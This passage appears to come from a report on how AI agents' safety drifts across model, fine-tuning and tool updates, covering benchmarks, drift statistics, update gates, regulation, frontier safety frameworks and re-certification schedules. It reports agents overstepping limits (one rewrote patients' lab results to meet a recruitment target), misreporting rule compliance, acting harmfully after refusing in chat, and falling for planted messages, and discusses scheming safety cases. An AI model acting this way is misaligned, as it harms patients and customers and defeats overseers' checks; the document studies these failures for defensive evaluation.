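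*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a more recent case. In mid-August 2025, shortly after ChatGPT-5 launched, the SpiralBench benchmark recorded about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones from it. When other researchers repeated the test in early October using the same model name, positive behaviours outnumbered negative ones by a similar margin. Different testers ran the two rounds, but their results for the older ChatGPT-4o were about the same, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. The model name was an alias, and using a dated version might have avoided the change. The new behaviour was better, but the August evaluation would have been just as out of date if the behaviour had become worse.

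### Is a newer version safer?

Even an announced upgrade may not make an agent safer. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four families of models that accept both images and text. People then rated how harmful the responses were. The attack success rates below come from the paper's appendix, which conflicts with some figures in its main text.

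| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 19% | GPT-5, 27% | +8 points |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19% | +10 points |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B, 62% | Pixtral Large, 55% | −7 points |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus, 39% | Qwen Omni, 34% | −5 points |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also refused less often, which probably accounts for some of the increase. The averages combine increases and decreases in vulnerability. GPT-5 was 18 points more vulnerable than GPT-4o to prompts with images, but 4 points less vulnerable to text-only prompts.

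The raters differed between the two rounds, with 17 in the first and 12 in the second. A stricter second group could have inflated all the newer models' rates, but would not explain why two rose and two fell. The Mistral comparison is also partly between a small model and a large one, so the improvement may not come from better safety training.

Studies of agents show the same mixed pattern. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, put agents under pressure to meet a target that they could reach only by breaking a rule. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a medical trial, but only 30 qualified. The agent, which ran on Minimax-M2.7, rewrote the lab results of the other 25 patients on file so that they qualified too. The researchers also compared nine models with their successors and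 found that misconduct had increased in four families and decreased in five. Each current model had at most 80 runs, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested 12 models as agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios and found that newer versions resisted attacks better in two model families. Attacks succeeded much less often against Gemini 3 Flash than against Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also succeeded less often against DeepSeek V4 Pro than against V3.2, but still worked about half the time on both DeepSeek models.

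Even two current models from one developer can respond differently to the same deception. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues planted Slack messages claiming that someone had reopened a solved support ticket. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted the claim in all three runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 checked the ticket's history and rejected it every time. An operator who replaced Opus with Sonnet to save money could make the agent vulnerable to a kind of deception it had previously resisted.

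In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) kept an agent's persona, memory and rules the same while switching between three open-weight models over 5,760 runs. Only some of the switches changed the agent's behaviour significantly. All three models claimed to comply fully with the rules, so an operator has to test the agent's behaviour rather than rely on the model's account of it.

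Repeating old attacks may not be enough to test an upgraded model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find new attacks on each generation of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. These figures are rough because each model was searched only three times, but Gemma 3 did worst every time. Attacks found on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. An operator who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and reran only the attacks that had worked on Gemma 2 would have seen almost all of them fail, even though Gemma 3 was easier to attack.

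### Fine-tuned and modified models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to prepare it for a particular job. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) saw signs of the same effect after fine-tuning two small open models on correct medical advice. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell by 31 points when it answered without first reasoning step by step. These estimates are imprecise because the test had only 35 requests. Kaplan also had not planned the comparison in advance.

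*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that safety training sometimes survives later training for helpfulness.

Operators can also load adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and merge several into one model. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging may undo the safety properties that each adapter had when its developers tested it. Spera's argument about combining safe parts applies to adapters too.

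Operators of downloaded models can keep the original and run both versions on the same tests, but users of a hosted model lose that option when the provider retires the old version.

### Counting different outcomes

The simplest measure of drift is the share of test requests on which two versions of an agent choose different outcomes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, write it as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

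where x is a request drawn from those the agent receives, and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing, asking a person for help or authorising an action. If the old and new versions choose differently on 20 of 200 test requests, the estimate of D is 10%.

D doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. The new version might refuse 10 harmful requests that the old one carried out, and carry out 10 others that the old one refused. D would be 10% even though the failure rate hadn't changed. D also misses changes within one type of outcome, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. If both versions answer a customer's email, but the new one includes another customer's address, D is zero for that request.

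Chance also adds to D. If a model refuses a borderline request 90% of the time, two runs of the same unchanged model will differ on that request with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this kind of disagreement in their 2023 comparison and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. An operator should therefore run the old version twice and check whether the new version disagrees with the old one more often than the two old runs disagree with each other.

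### A calibrated test for drift

Kaplan developed a more careful method for measuring changes in a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. It works as follows:

1. The tester writes about 30 questions for each tendency, with six wordings of each question.
2. Each version of the model answers everything twice, and a separate model classifies the answers as aligned or not.
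3. The tester compares the two sets of answers from the same version. Any difference between them is noise, so this null test shows how much apparent drift to expect when nothing has changed.
4. The tester subtracts the old version's share of aligned answers from the new version's. The result is the drift, in percentage points.
5. To calculate an interval for the drift, the tester repeatedly resamples whole questions, because six wordings of one question are not six independent pieces of evidence.

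The null test worked well. Across 40 model set-ups, two sets of answers about self-interest from the same model differed by 0.6 points on average. Only two of the 40 differences were statistically significant, which is what chance would produce.

Kaplan also reports how large a change each comparison could have missed. The minimum detectable drift, the smallest change the test would find 80% of the time, is 2.8 standard errors. For questions about self-interest, this minimum was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering and between 6.5 and 11 points in the noisier set-ups.

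When the test finds no significant drift, Kaplan gives an equivalence bound, the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole 90% interval. If the interval runs from −3 to +1 points, the bound is ±3. The evaluator can then report that any change is probably no larger than 3 points, which is more informative than reporting no significant drift.

To see whether the method detects real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers about self-interest moved by only 1.2 points, with a bound of about ±3. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model showed a drift of 30 points. The bound was correct for the setting tested, but it would have misled an operator who later turned reasoning off to save money. The record of M should therefore include the reasoning setting, and evaluators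 should test the model with reasoning on and off if the operator might change the setting.

Combining all the tendencies into one score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan tested only two small models and did not test provider updates. The questions were in chat form, and most looked like test questions, so the evaluation could miss drift in a model that behaves better when tested. Chat answers may also be a poor guide to how an agent acts. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that models often refused a request in words but made the harmful tool call when they had the tool. In the worst cases, they did this for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The example company should therefore apply the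 same statistics to its agent's actions, such as the emails it tries to send.

### Detecting a silent update from outside

An operator can't run these tests all day, so a cheap signal that something has changed would be useful. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test for an ordinary customer who can only send requests and read replies. The customer collects replies at the start and again later, then decides between two hypotheses:

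- H₀: θ₀ = θ₁, so the model's parameters are the same.
- H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁, so they have changed.

A good test for model changes rarely raises false alarms, rarely misses a change, and needs few requests. For example, a customer could send the same short prompt 200 times each month and count how often each word comes first in the reply. If a word that began half the replies in June begins three-quarters of them in July, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

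Some providers also return log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word or part of a word was according to the model. These can reveal a small change in the model before it affects the output text. They vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses a statistical test instead of looking for an exact match. Only 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log-probabilities on request.

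Both methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. A harmless hardware change might raise an alarm, and a fault that affects few requests might go undetected. If a routing error affects 16% of requests at random, a single daily probe has an 84% chance of missing it on any given day. The methods are therefore most useful for deciding when to run the slower safety tests.

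### Compatibility gates

Chishti and colleagues propose that operators treat a new model like any other software update and adopt it only if it passes their own tests. The operator first writes a contract, which lists measurable requirements for the model's behaviour. The operator then builds a set of tests for each type of risk and runs every test several times. A compatibility gate compares each set's results with the contract and blocks the update for review if any set does not meet the requirements.

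In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted output every time and have no violations in its security tests. Separate limits prevent a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another, as can happen with an overall score like Kaplan's.

The example company could have separate groups of tests for hidden instructions in emails, disclosure of customer data and unapproved changes to code. It would also need to include ordinary tasks, because a gate that counted only violations would favour a model that does little useful work. In the benchmark by Sadon and colleagues, Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations, but it completed the task correctly in only 30 of 123 runs. The benchmark also includes harmless versions of several risky tasks, so that a model can't get a good score by refusing everything.

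*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), a guide to agents for industrial equipment, recommends a similar routine. The operator records the model's name with every decision and replays saved fault scenarios after each update. A separate program checks whether the agent's proposed actions are acceptable, even if the wording of its answers has changed.

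A safety evaluation that a model must pass before deployment can block an announced upgrade or a newly fine-tuned model. When a provider retires a model, the evaluation can help the operator choose a replacement, but it can't keep the old model available. An unannounced update reaches the agent before any test runs, so the operator needs a fallback, such as switching to another approved model or temporarily requiring an employee to approve every action.

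The evidence for gates is still thin. Chishti and colleagues tried their method by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Results were stable for database and authentication tasks but varied more between models for tasks with structured output. One function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the model, but identical prompts also gave different results within their trial, so the failure may have been due to chance. They chose their thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that they don't yet have a way to ensure the tests cover enough of a model's behaviour.

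A small company can't repeat a laboratory's safety evaluation. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200 pages, and some of its results come from internal versions that customers can't use. But the developer can test for general dangers, such as help with weapons, so the company's gate only needs to check whether its own agent still handles its email and code safely. A few hundred saved cases would be a manageable start.

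This division of work depends on the developer's results applying to the model that the company receives. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers, and outsiders could not confirm this for any of them. The company also still has to find attacks that work on the new model. The Gemma results suggest that saved attacks are a poor substitute for new ones, and few small companies have staff who can search for new ones.

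## When do regulators and AI developers require a new assessment?

A small company that can't search for new attacks might hope that rules require others to do so at the right time. Existing rules require a new assessment on a set date, after a material change to the product, or when a model's capability grows.

The issue tracker update described earlier is enough to compare them. It adds an optional argument to the search tool that sends search results to any web address. Suppose the update is released as version 2.5.0, following 2.4.1. It is a minor release because every old call still works.

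### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Article 43(4), as reproduced by Springlex, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using the system.

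*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For the new assessment, the EU's general guide to product rules lets companies reuse tests of anything the change did not affect. Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank series that Apple, Microsoft and other companies support.

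The provider first judges whether a change requires a new assessment by comparing it with its own original assessment. This gives the provider some control over the result, since describing many possible changes at the start leaves fewer unforeseen ones later. A customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

Changes to third-party components can count as substantial modifications. Recital 128 of the Act mentions a change of operating system, which is usually someone else's product. Schnurr gives the example of a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, making the tool's predictions noticeably more or less accurate. Whether this change is substantial depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated such updates. Schnurr also suggests that official guidelines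 should list added tools, new agent software and revised system prompts among the changes that may alter a system's risk. The EU's AI Office was still preparing those guidelines in June 2026.

The definition works poorly for systems that feed into each other. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and two others use that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and to set the alarm threshold on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not substantial. But the same risk estimate now describes a different group of patients, and the ward alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them. Each system's assessment can remain valid while the combination becomes less safe, much as two tools that pass separate tests can be dangerous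 in the same agent.

The example agent handles bug reports, which is not a listed purpose, so the high-risk rules don't apply to it. If the company started using it to rank job applicants, the company would become the provider of a high-risk system. If staff only asked it to summarise applicants' CVs, it would be less clear whether the high-risk rules applied. Schnurr adds that the Act is not well suited to agents that drift into a high-risk activity without anyone deciding to use them for it.

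Even for high-risk systems, these duties have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act partly because the technical standards were late, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that systems already on the market have a grace period. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, this period ends when a system's design changes significantly, so an update could bring an old system under the rules for the first time.

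Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may fit the tracker's update better. It covers the security of software and connected products and defines substantial modification in almost the same way. Schnurr reports that the European Commission's draft guidance lists questions for judging a software update, such as whether it enables new attack scenarios. The tracker's new argument enables one, because an attacker could try to use it to get internal bug reports sent out. If the vendor's original risk assessment did not anticipate this attack, the release could be a substantial modification despite its minor version number.

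### Medical devices, security certificates and card payments

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get some future changes authorised in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, provided it follows the method.

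Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying security products such as firewalls and smart cards. Each certificate covers one named version of a product. Under the standard's assurance continuity rules, the developer of a changed product writes an impact analysis that lists the changes and their effects on the earlier evidence. If a certification body decides that the changes are minor, it can extend the certificate to the new version. Otherwise, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again. The EU's version of the scheme also allows a reassessment when the product has stayed the same but the threats have changed, a case few other rules cover.

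The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires organisations that handle card data to scan their systems for vulnerabilities at least every three months and after any significant change. The changes it lists as significant include major software upgrades, new flows of card data and changes to outside service providers.

The table assumes that the example agent falls under each rule in turn and that the tracker's server is part of the assessed system.

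| Rule | Who decides whether a change is significant | Does a third-party component count? | Result for the new argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, subject to the authorities | Yes, if it affects compliance or purpose | New assessment if it affects compliance and was unforeseen |
| FDA change plan | The FDA in advance for planned changes; otherwise the manufacturer, subject to the FDA | Yes, because the manufacturer is responsible for the whole device | No new application if the plan covers it; otherwise it depends on the effect on safety |
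| Common Criteria | The certification body, using the developer's analysis | Yes, if it is inside the certified boundary | Version 2.5.0 is uncertified until the body accepts it |
| PCI DSS | The organisation, using the standard's list, and its assessor if it has one | Yes, including changes to service providers | New scan if card data could take a new route |

Common Criteria is the strictest of the four in this case, because the certificate doesn't cover a new version until someone has reviewed it. The other three rules depend on someone noticing what the argument does. A company that sorted updates by version number would probably classify this one as routine and never consider whether it was significant.

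The required check also has to be able to detect the problems a change can cause. A PCI vulnerability scan looks mainly for known flaws and unsafe settings. The new argument works as its developers intended, so a scan could run on time and find nothing wrong.

### From growth in compute to regular reports

The companies that develop the most capable models set their own rules in safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing models for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and on the safeguards each danger requires. Several early frameworks tied new tests to increases in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first framework called for evaluations at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The last two also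 limited how much fine-tuning could accumulate between tests.

All three companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, replaced the compute trigger with a commitment to publish risk reports every three to six months. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lists events that trigger a new assessment: new frontier models, agentic systems that substantially increase capability, and significant changes to a model's deployment that make earlier reports inapplicable.

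Google DeepMind tests its models at regular intervals and sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability as a safety margin. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will not reach the dangerous level.

Scheduled assessments have one clear advantage over those triggered by training compute, because they also cover models that become more capable through better tools or longer reasoning without any more training. The tracker's update, for example, leaves the effective compute of the example agent's model unchanged, so the ratio of new compute to old is still 1.

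Regular reports will at least appear, but less often than tools change. At the rate measured for public MCP servers, a company with ten servers would see about eight tool updates a month that might expand what its agent can do, or 24 to 48 between one risk report and the next. The reports are also about Anthropic's models and safeguards, so even one published the day after the tracker's update would not mention it.

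OpenAI's wording comes closest to covering changes in agents, since a model with new tools may count as an agentic system or a changed deployment. But the framework governs OpenAI's own release decisions and does not require the company's customers to retest when they connect another server.

### How firm are these commitments?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

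The researchers acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a young field, and they measured written commitments rather than what companies do. But the wording matters for anyone who relies on a trigger, because many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions and often leave unclear who has the final say. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether a company retested "as appropriate" than whether it published a report within six months.

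The frameworks also change from version to version, as software does. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version that could be found of the twelve companies' frameworks and compared consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or blog post, disclosed every material change.

As an invented example, suppose a framework promises tests "every three months" and the next version promises them "regularly". If the changelog states that the company removed the fixed interval, Zhu counts the change as announced. If it states only that the company updated its evaluation commitments, the change is partially announced. If it doesn't mention evaluations at all, the change is silent. The strict and lenient rates are

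strict = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient = silent / all material changes

Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight revisions that came with some account of the changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The share of unannounced changes is 30% if only silent changes count (the lenient rate) and 64% if partially announced ones count too (the strict rate). xAI published no account for four further revisions.

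Anthropic made 86 material changes between version 2.2 and version 3.0, which introduced the regular risk reports. Of these, 58 were silent by the strict standard and 27 by the lenient one. One of the 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its other revisions, but not for this one.

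Excluding entirely new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Weakened commitments were silent by the strict standard more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). Developers repeatedly removed numbers from their triggers and thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but later referred only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

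The rates depend on judgement and on the unit counted. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. Zhu was the only human coder. The other coders were Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, and they agreed only weakly with Zhu about which changes had been announced. Most of the disagreement was over what counted as partially announced, so the lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one.

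When a large developer materially modifies its framework, California requires it to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office with a changelog. Zhu argues that both rules allow a vague summary and proposes that companies list every changed commitment. Without such a list, an operator who relies on a developer's promise to retest every few months has to compare the old and new versions to find out whether the promise is still there.

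### How long is a safety case valid?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for the internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It said that a model would need both enough awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to do this, and that tests had shown Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

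*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines how long the safety case should hold. DeepMind had extended it to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers object that this limit is informal and has no measurable criteria. They are more concerned that the company spends those months trying to make its models better at planning, creativity and understanding others' beliefs, because these abilities make a model both more useful and better at deception. Engineers in other industries rarely try to build something that a safety case assumes is absent while that case is still in effect.

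The reviewers recommend that a safety case for an AI system include three things:

- **Triggers for reassessment**, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats.
- **Monitoring**, so that odd behaviour and near misses in real use lead to a new estimate of the risk.
- **Limits of validity**, stated as a model version, a deployment and capability thresholds beyond which the case no longer holds.

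The third item requires a clear description of the system, and the reviewers could not find one. They could not determine whether the case covered only the model's weights or also the software and tools around it, or what should happen when those changed. It is therefore unclear whether the case still holds after the tracker's update. The tracker's new argument may invalidate a case that covers the whole deployment, but it would not affect one that covers only the weights.

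The review shows how hard it is to keep such cases current. Six people each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, which is roughly four months of work for one person. If they had started the day DeepMind published its case, they would have used three months of the four-month limit. The same team working full-time could have finished in about three weeks, but the limit would still leave little time for the company to reply and revise.

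Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, some of the missing detail is easier to excuse, but the missing expiry conditions would still matter to anyone who copied the format.

### Certificates that depend on an agent's tools

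*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a rule designed for agents and defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The roles are operator, who directs all the work, then collaborator, consultant, approver and observer, who can only watch and switch the agent off. The example agent is roughly at the fourth level, approver, because it works alone but an employee has to approve its emails and code changes.

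Under the proposal, an independent body would issue a certificate stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent along with evidence of how it involves its users, and the body would run its own tests. The certificate would apply to particular technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, and to a particular environment. A change to either could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. The researchers give the example of a new tool that can edit a database, which creates new situations where the agent ought to ask for approval. Renewal could be faster for minor updates.

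Of the rules and proposals discussed so far, this one comes closest to covering the evaluated configuration. Its certificate covers the tools, T, so the tracker's update could clearly require a renewal. But the certificate only concerns how much the agent does without its user, and an agent can ask for every approval it should and still persuade a tired employee to approve a harmful email.

The workload could be a bigger problem. At the rates measured for public MCP servers, the example company's ten servers would produce about 24 changed tool definitions and 11 new tools a month. If each one invalidated the certificate, the company would need more than one renewal per working day. The workload therefore depends largely on which changes count as minor, which the proposal does not specify. The non-amplification rule of Ameur and colleagues would be one way to decide.

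### Does catastrophic risk depend mainly on the model?

The developers' triggers mostly concern the model, while most changes in an agent happen in its packages, tools, skills and services. A defender of the frameworks can reply that this is deliberate, because the frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes, and the ability to design a weapon or run a major cyberattack comes mainly from the model's knowledge and planning ability. Adding an argument to a search tool will not enable a weak model to design a weapon. Developers also can't test every agent that their customers build, so it is sensible to test the model that all those agents share.

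Some evidence supports this reply. In Gringras's experiment, two of three ways of organising a model's work barely changed its average safety score. When the harm comes from advice, such as instructions for making a pathogen, the model's knowledge probably matters far more than its tools.

Other results do not fit as easily. In the harness comparisons described earlier, the software and instructions around a model strongly affected how many programming tasks it solved, how many harmful chemistry requests it answered and how readily it compromised infrastructure. Stelling and colleagues also note that better software around a model, or a new kind of attack, can make new safeguards necessary even when the model's own capabilities stay the same.

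Harm can also come from access rather than exceptional ability. Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code that sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below their $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and neither case involved a scheming AI. But in both cases, ordinary software did the damage because it had privileged access and the usual checks failed. An agent with similar access could cause a similar accident without a more capable model.

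The reply is reasonable when the concern is dangerous knowledge, but much weaker for agents that can act on important systems. For those agents, a new permission or a lost approval rule can raise the risk as much as a new model can, so a sensible trigger for a new assessment would include these changes as well as new models.

The example company mainly worries that the tracker's new argument could leak a few hundred customers' bug reports. That loss would be serious for the company but far below the level of harm that the developers' frameworks address. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply either, nor would the medical or certification rules, and the payment-card rules would apply only if the agent handled card data. If it didn't, none of these rules or frameworks would require a new test after the update, and the company would have to decide for itself whether to run one.

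## How often should an agent be re-certified?

No outside rule would make the example company retest its agent after most updates, so the company needs its own schedule for re-certification. Re-certifying means deciding again, on fresh evidence, that a safety claim about the agent still holds. If the company does this too rarely, it relies on results for an agent it no longer runs, but running a full evaluation for every changed or added tool would require more than one evaluation per working day. The best schedule depends on how quickly the configuration changes, what a test costs and what the test can detect.

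### How long does a configuration stay the same?

A configuration stays the same only while every part of it does. Let S₁(t) be the chance that the first part is unchanged t days after the evaluation, S₂(t) the chance for the second part, and so on. If the parts change independently, the chance that the whole configuration is unchanged is the product of these survival shares:

P(t) = S₁(t) × S₂(t) × … × Sₙ(t)

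Bharti found that 11.9% of server entries in the official MCP registry change within 30 days, so each server has an 88.1% chance of keeping the same entry over that period. For the example agent's ten servers, the chance that no entry changes is 0.881^10, or about 28%.

| Days since the evaluation | All ten entries unchanged | All ten descriptions unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28% | 71% |
| 60 | 17% | 57% |
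| 89 | 12% | 49% |

An error in the survival share grows quickly across ten servers. Compounding the daily rate, the mistake described earlier, gives each server a 35.8% chance of changing in 30 days, which would make the chance that all ten entries are unchanged seem to be about 1%.

If the company pins the four servers it runs itself, only the six remote servers can change without its involvement, and the chance of a month with no changes rises to 0.881^6, or about 47%.

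These results assume that servers change independently, which isn't quite true. The ten busiest publishers made 17.7% of the changes Bharti recorded, and a publisher may update several servers at once. A month without changes would be more likely if some servers shared a publisher, and its probability would reach 88% if all ten servers always changed together.

The company's servers may also be less stable than typical registry entries. At the rate Ameur and colleagues found in a sample of mostly popular servers, ten servers would average about 24 changed tool definitions a month, so a month without any would be rare. A registry entry is also only a proxy for what a server does. Bharti notes that nobody has yet measured how often live tools need rescanning.

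Most changes are harmless, so a 28% chance of an unchanged configuration doesn't mean a 28% chance that the safety result still holds. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, focus on the result itself. They define the confidence that a decision deserves given the evidence for it, and sketch how this confidence falls if nobody collects new evidence:

confidence(t) = confidence(0) × e^(−λt)

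The paper suggests that a simple, stable system may keep its approval for years, while an agent in a shifting market may need re-certification "on the order of weeks". It does not measure the decay rate, λ, for any system. It presents the decay curve as an illustration and notes that real decay is often sudden.

The registry data fit an interval of weeks if the only question is whether something has changed. If changes come at a steady or slowing pace during the first 30 days, the chance that at least one of ten entries has changed passes 50% within about 17 days. The chance that none has changed is 28% at 30 days. An exponential curve through that point would predict 8% at 60 days and 2% at 89 days, but the table shows 17% and 12%. Servers that change often tend to do so early, and the remaining ones are more stable. Srivastava and Sah recommend basing the schedule on a measured decay rate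 instead of a customary interval, but no one has yet measured that rate for agent safety.

### The cheapest fixed interval

Engineers have the same problem with any equipment that can fail unnoticed. Inspecting it more often costs more but shortens the time that faults go undetected. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* defines the best schedule as the one that minimizes the expected total cost of inspections and undetected faults.

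Suppose each check costs c, harmful changes arrive at a rate of r per day, and each one does h of harm per day until a check finds it. If the company checks every T days, it spends c/T per day on checks. A harmful change can come at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, a standard result in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*. The total cost per day is therefore

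c/T + rhT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + rh/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c / (rh))

Suppose a full evaluation costs $5,000, a harmful change arrives every 100 days on average (r = 0.01), and each harmful change costs the company $1,000 a day until it is detected. The best interval is √(10,000/10), or about 32 days. The company would then spend about $158 a day on evaluations and lose the same amount to undetected harm, because the two costs are always equal at the best interval.

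Computer scientists use the same formula to decide how often a large computer should save its work in case it crashes, as in *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009). *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) found that the formula also works for errors that go unnoticed at first, as long as the time between errors is long compared with the time needed to detect them and recover.

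For agents, r and h are guesses. The example company might see about eight tool updates a month that could expand what its agent can do, so r = 0.01 means roughly one in 27 is harmful. The true share could easily be ten times higher or lower. The table shows the best re-certification interval when an evaluation costs $5,000.

| Harmful changes | Harm of $100 a day | Harm of $1,000 a day | Harm of $10,000 a day |
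|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 days | 316 days | 100 days | 32 days |
| One in 100 days | 100 days | 32 days | 10 days |
| One in 10 days | 32 days | 10 days | 3 days |

The answer ranges from three days to more than ten months. Fortunately, choosing a somewhat wrong interval isn't very expensive. If T* is the best interval, using T instead multiplies the total cost by

(T/T* + T*/T) / 2

An interval twice as long as the best one raises the cost by only 25%. If harm is $1,000 a day and the company knows only that harmful changes arrive somewhere between once in 10 days and once in 1,000 days, it can still re-certify every 32 days and pay at most 74% more than it would have if it had known the true rate.

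The formula also assumes that every check finds every harmful change. If each check had only a 50% chance of finding a harmful change, the change would last 1.5 intervals on average instead of half an interval, and the best interval in the first example would fall from 32 days to about 18. More frequent checks help only when misses are due to chance. If the test cases don't include the relevant attack, the company will miss the problem however often it checks.

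### Attacks that end before the next check

A regular check may well miss a malicious release that is available only briefly. If the release is online for three hours and the company checks once in a 30-day month, the chance of checking during those hours is 3/720, or about 0.4%. Even a daily check has only a 12.5% chance.

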